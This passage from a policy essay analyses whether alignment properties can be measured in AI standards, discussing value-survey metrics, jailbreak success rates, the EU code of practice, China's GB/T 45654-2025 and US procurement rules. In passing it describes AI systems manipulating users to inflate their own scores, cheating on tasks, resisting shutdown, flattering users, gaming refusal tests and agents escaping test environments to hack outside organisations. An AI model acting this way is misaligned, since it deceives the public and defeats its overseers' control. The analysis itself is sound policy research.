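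Conformity with a text therefore passes the feasibility test when the text is clear. An auditor could use the score to compare versions of a model or to check a developer's advertising, but not to prove that violations never happen.

### Agreement with human values

The obvious way to measure a model's agreement with human values is to compare its answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'.

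For a yes-or-no question, their measure is 1 minus the difference between the model's share of "yes" answers and the population's. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time to an invented question about whether the state should ban gambling advertisements, while 70% of people in region A and 30% in region B say yes.

| Reference population | Share who agree | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 70% | 0.90 |
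| Region B | 30% | 0.70 |
| Both regions, equally populous | 50% | 0.90 |
| Both regions, with B three times as populous | 40% | 0.80 |

Every score in the table is correct, and any competent tester would get the same ones. But with a pass mark of 0.85, the model would pass in region A and fail in region B, and a committee can't determine from the polls which population to use.

The choice has similar effects with real data. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries. By default, the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When the model was told to answer as people in a particular country would, its answers moved towards opinion there, but it sometimes relied on stereotypes.

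A perfect match between a model's survey answers and a population's might not be desirable. If 30% of the population hold a prejudice, the model scores perfectly on that question by expressing the prejudice 30% of the time. Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a model behaves, since it can endorse honesty in a questionnaire and then cheat on a task.

Großmann divides the difficulty into deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their wishes change. AI systems may cause some of that change. In the example, the model scores 0.90 in a population that is evenly split on banning gambling advertisements. If it persuades 10% of the population to switch from "no" to "yes", 60% will support the ban and the model will score 1.00 without having improved. A manipulative chatbot with enough users could raise its own alignment score this way.

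One possible solution, which Großmann attributes to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of looking for a single correct set of values. Großmann replies that people then have to define a fair process. That is difficult, but an auditor can at least check whether a developer followed a stated process, as under IEEE 7000.

Agreement with human values in general therefore fails the feasibility test because nobody has settled whose values to use, which is a bigger obstacle than measurement. This conclusion doesn't depend on LaCroix's argument that measuring misalignment is circular.

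### Robustness and fairness under the same test

AI standards already include robustness and fairness, so the argument that standards treat alignment unequally depends on whether those two would pass the same test of measurability.

Robustness to attack can be measured about as well as cheating can. Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt gets GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons. If every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and a 76% chance within 100. Real attackers also learn from their failures. The score therefore means little unless a standard specifies the tester's skill and number of attempts, just as a score for cheating means little without the setting. Mathematical proof is no easier, because verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network can take impractically long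 in the worst case.

Fairness has more in common with human values. Großmann describes a well-known method for removing gender bias from the numerical representations of words. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", because they judged the first to be a stereotype and the second to be part of the word's meaning. Most people would agree, but it was still a judgment. Choosing between conflicting measures of fairness, as with the bank's loans, also takes judgment.

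| Property | Can a tester repeat the score? | How well does it capture the property? | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by agents | Yes, in a fixed setting | Fairly well for known kinds | The setting and the acceptable rate |
| Persuasion | Yes, with enough participants | Well for persuasion, poorly for manipulation | Which influence is illegitimate |
| Flattery | Mostly, within one test | Partly | Which kinds count |
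| Conformity with a text | In clear cases | Well where the text is precise | What the text should require |
| Agreement with human values | Yes, for a chosen population | Poorly | Whose values count |
| Robustness to attack | Yes, for a fixed set of attacks | Fairly well for known attacks | How determined an attacker to assume |
| Fairness | Yes, for a chosen measure | It depends on one's idea of fairness | Which measure to use |

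A committee that applied a measurability criterion consistently would treat cheating the same way as robustness. It would also find it as hard to set a limit on unfairness as on disagreement with human values. Yet standards writers accept fairness as a subject and let companies choose how to measure it, and the same approach would work for values.

Tests of agents' behaviour were much scarcer when ISO published its AI management standard in 2023 and NIST finished its list of risks in 2024. That may partly excuse leaving out cheating and deception then, but a lack of metrics is a weak reason to leave them out of the next revision.

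## Rules that do set requirements on values and behaviour

The European Union, China and the United States have all written rules about the values or behaviour of AI models without waiting for researchers to agree on a valid test. An EU code of practice names misalignment as a source of risk. A Chinese national standard sets pass marks for political content. The US government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral. Only the Chinese document is a standard in the strict sense, so it bears most directly on the claim.

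### The EU code of practice

The EU code covers general-purpose models, which JTC 21's standards leave out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The experts expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined in July 2026 how its safety,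 security and transparency work aligns with the code.

The safety chapter deals with systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four that every signatory must assess. Two are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two concern behaviour:

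- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The listed causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception and power-seeking.
- **Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It covers attempts aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

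The code also has a list of "propensities", its word for what a model tends to do. The ten entries are:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use abilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to make things up or obscure sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness, or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind someone in a similar position
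8. harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
9. collusion with other AI systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems

The list includes misalignment and deception, which MIRI had asked NIST a year earlier to put in a category of their own. Entries did not need a metric to be included. The code requires developers to consider them as possible sources of risk when working out what harm their models could do, but it sets no limit on misalignment itself.

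For each of the four named risks, a developer has to:

1. **Write scenarios** for how the harm could happen, such as a chatbot that shifts the beliefs of millions of voters with false claims.
2. **Test the model's** capabilities, its propensities or its effects, and include open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody expected. Qualified outside evaluators normally have to test it too.
3. **Estimate** how likely and how severe the harm is.
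4. **Define levels of risk**, called tiers, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it isn't, the developer can't proceed until it has reduced the risk.
5. **Monitor the model** after release and report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of the company's systems, the developer has five days from finding out to report it.

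By the time of release, the developer must also give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must state the principles the model is meant to follow and how the model should rank them, but the code doesn't prescribe those principles. A developer that wanted its chatbot to please users above all would have to disclose this, but could still sign the code.

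### What the code does without a good test

The code partly allows for risks that nobody can measure well. Developers can express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks where poor data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Developers must set a safety margin that allows for tests understating what a model can do, and if they can't find qualified outside evaluators, they must account for the extra uncertainty. A missing metric is therefore a reason for more caution, which is close to what MIRI wanted from NIST.

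The tiers are stricter because they must be "measurable". A developer has to define them by the model's capabilities and may add propensities. It must use tiers for the four named risks, but it can use different criteria for other risks it identifies if tiers don't suit them. The drafters therefore required a measurable tier for harmful manipulation, one of the four, when there was no good test for it.

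METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, shows the result. A model reaches one of its tiers for loss of control when it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. For manipulation, the template has only a bracketed note that the developer should define a measurable tier.

The requirement to measure encourages developers to substitute what they can measure for the risk itself. A developer that needs a measurable tier for manipulation will be tempted to use persuasion scores, though they are a weak proxy. For loss of control, it can measure how long a model works alone without finding out whether the model's goals match anyone's intentions. But the requirement applies only to risks already listed in the code, so a developer that lacks a test has to solve that problem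 and can't use it as a reason to leave the risk out.

The drafting history supports this reading. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the chairs told companies not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. Although the code lost its own performance metrics, the final text still lists misalignment.

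### China's 31 risks

China's standard has many more numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 for companies assessing their own services. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the 2025 standard.

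The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting violence or obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health |
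| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

The socialist core values are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including harmony, freedom and patriotism. The standard lists kinds of content that count as violations, which a reviewer can look for in a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot promotes harmony. This again substitutes a proxy for the values, though here the authority that chose the values also approved the proxy.

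To test a service, the provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

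People check one sample of answers to the first bank and software checks another, and both samples must reach 90%. That pass mark is in the body of the standard, but the sizes of the banks and samples and the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", so those figures are less binding.

Suppose reviewers find risky content in 72 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers. The other 92.8% are clean, which is enough to pass. The chatbot also refuses 288 (96%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the required minimum of 285. But it refuses 18 (6%) of the 300 legitimate questions, three over the limit of 15. A service has to achieve every expected result, so this one fails.

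The 90% applies to all the risks together, so a chatbot can pass while failing completely on one of them. The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider chooses how to distribute the remaining 870. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern ethnic hatred, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave a hateful answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points.

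The standard regulates accuracy less strictly than political content. Providers must take technical measures to make answers more accurate, and an assessor checks that these measures exist, but there is no general pass mark. Researchers have measured accuracy for decades, so measurability can't explain why the standard sets a pass mark for conformity with official values but not for accuracy.

The standard is strong evidence that a committee can write a metric for values, but much weaker evidence that it can write one for deception and similar behaviour. The 31 risks it lists do not include a model cheating on a task, misleading its developer or resisting shutdown. A reviewer can find forbidden content by reading an answer, but may need to check an agent's actions to discover that it cheated.

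### Federal purchasing in the United States

On July 23, 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
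- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), that December. It requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. *Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026), an acquisition letter issued that May, applies the requirement to the department's own purchasing. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires on December 11, 2027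 unless the office extends it.

An agency must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general email inbox is enough

A vendor can supply all four without measuring truthfulness or neutrality. If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask about training, the standing instructions given to the model, and the results of any bias tests. The guidance sets no minimum score for a model, but it suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could request one speech for a tax rise and another against it, then compare their length and tone and check whether the model refused either.

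The neutrality principle would be hard to turn into a metric because it forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments. Testing a model's answers can show that it leans one way, but not that its developers intended it to. The model's standing instructions might show that intent, but an agency receives them only if it makes an additional request.

Agencies enforce the requirements through contracts. Vought tells them to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that vendors that break the rules could lose federal business. Vendors therefore have a reason to take the principles seriously even without a pass mark, but they can't know in advance how much bias an agency will tolerate.

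### Who chose the values and what anyone checks

| | EU code | Chinese standard | US purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixed the values? | Legislators protected fundamental rights, appointed experts named the risks, and developers write their models' principles | The state | The president |
| Which came first? | The duty, with no good test yet for manipulation | The values, followed by question banks and pass marks | The principles, with no common test since |
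| What does someone check? | The developer's framework, test results and reports | Samples of answers, and company records | Documents, and test results on request |
| What can the authority do? | Demand information or access to a model, or order a recall | Use the results in registration | End the contract |

These rules would treat the flattering chatbot differently. If it gave up a correct answer whenever a user objected, it would arguably breach the American truth-seeking principle, although nobody has to test for this. The Chinese standard covers flattery only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as endangering someone's mental health. The EU code would probably cover flattery that a developer or a political campaign used to change beliefs on a large scale, but would be less likely to cover a chatbot that merely praises bad business plans.

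### Whether metrics follow authority

One explanation for these rules is that a government can decide which values count without the broad agreement an ISO committee needs to write a requirement about values. Once the government has decided, somebody can write questions to test for those values.

China fits this explanation best. The state had already decided which content was unacceptable, so the companies and researchers on the drafting committee had to agree on how many questions to ask and how many bad answers to allow, not on politics. The first draft of the 2024 document appeared in October 2023, and the final national standard followed 18 months later.

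But authority alone may not explain the metric. Chinese internet companies had for years used keyword lists and human moderators to screen posts for much of the same content, so the drafters had methods to build on. The standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Setting a pass mark might have been much harder for a property that no company had screened for.

The second half of the explanation fits the United States poorly. The president set the principles in July 2025, and more than sixteen months later the purchasing guidance still has no common test. Someone could have written one, since CAISI had already tested DeepSeek's models for political bias. But the guidance doesn't require a measurement, and its scope excludes agencies' work on tests for general use.

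The EU used its authority to include manipulation and loss of control in the code, which then required measurable tiers. This requirement has not produced a good measure of manipulation. At the third meeting of the code's signatory taskforce, companies were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

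Authority therefore seems to be enough to get a value or a behaviour into a rule. A metric is more likely to follow when the authority also demands a pass mark and a violation is visible in a single answer. This pattern is tentative because it rests on three cases, only one of which produced a pass mark. It does suggest that what ISO often lacks is the power to decide whose values count, since neither the American nor the European rule-makers had a better test for the properties they adopted.

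### Objections to the three rules

When a government imposes values, a test for them measures obedience to that government. Since "harming the national image" is one of China's 31 risks, a chatbot could lose marks for accurately criticising the state. The American principles sound more even-handed, but the administration judging whether a model is neutral has its own political views, and an agency may notice bias in only one direction. The EU's position is easier to defend because elected legislators adopted the Act, courts interpret fundamental rights, and the code leaves developers to state their own principles.

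This objection is a good reason not to copy the Chinese standard, but it doesn't show that requiring measurable metrics pushes value alignment out of AI safety standards, because a requirement about bad values is still a requirement about values. The objection does limit what an international committee can learn from these cases. ISO can borrow the method of question banks and samples, but it has no authority to supply the list of values to test.

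A chatbot that refused every question would score 100% on China's first two tests, because it would produce no forbidden content. The third test is meant to catch this, and the standard also requires a model to answer anything that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or harmful content. But the provider writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones. The third test's question bank must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, with at least 20 questions on each. In a bank of 500, 20 questions are 4% of the total, so a chatbot could refuse every question about China's political system and still usually stay below the 5% limit on refusals, as long as it answered everything else.

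A stricter limit for each subject would largely fix this. If the model could refuse at most one question in 20 about China's political system, it would have to discuss the subject. The weakness is therefore in how the test combines its results, which isn't a reason to stop measuring refusals.

The EU code contains duties that nobody can enforce. It often uses words such as "appropriate" and requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", and this language is too subjective for an ISO requirement. It was also unclear who inside a company should be responsible for which risks, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist.

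Vague duties can still work if a competent regulator examines how companies fulfil them, but the regulator needs enough staff to do this. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the code had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. Precise numerical requirements don't guarantee enforcement either. The translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

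European enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from testing environments and hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. If it doesn't, the obstacle will be the law's scope, since nobody needs a metric to see that an agent broke into another organisation's systems.
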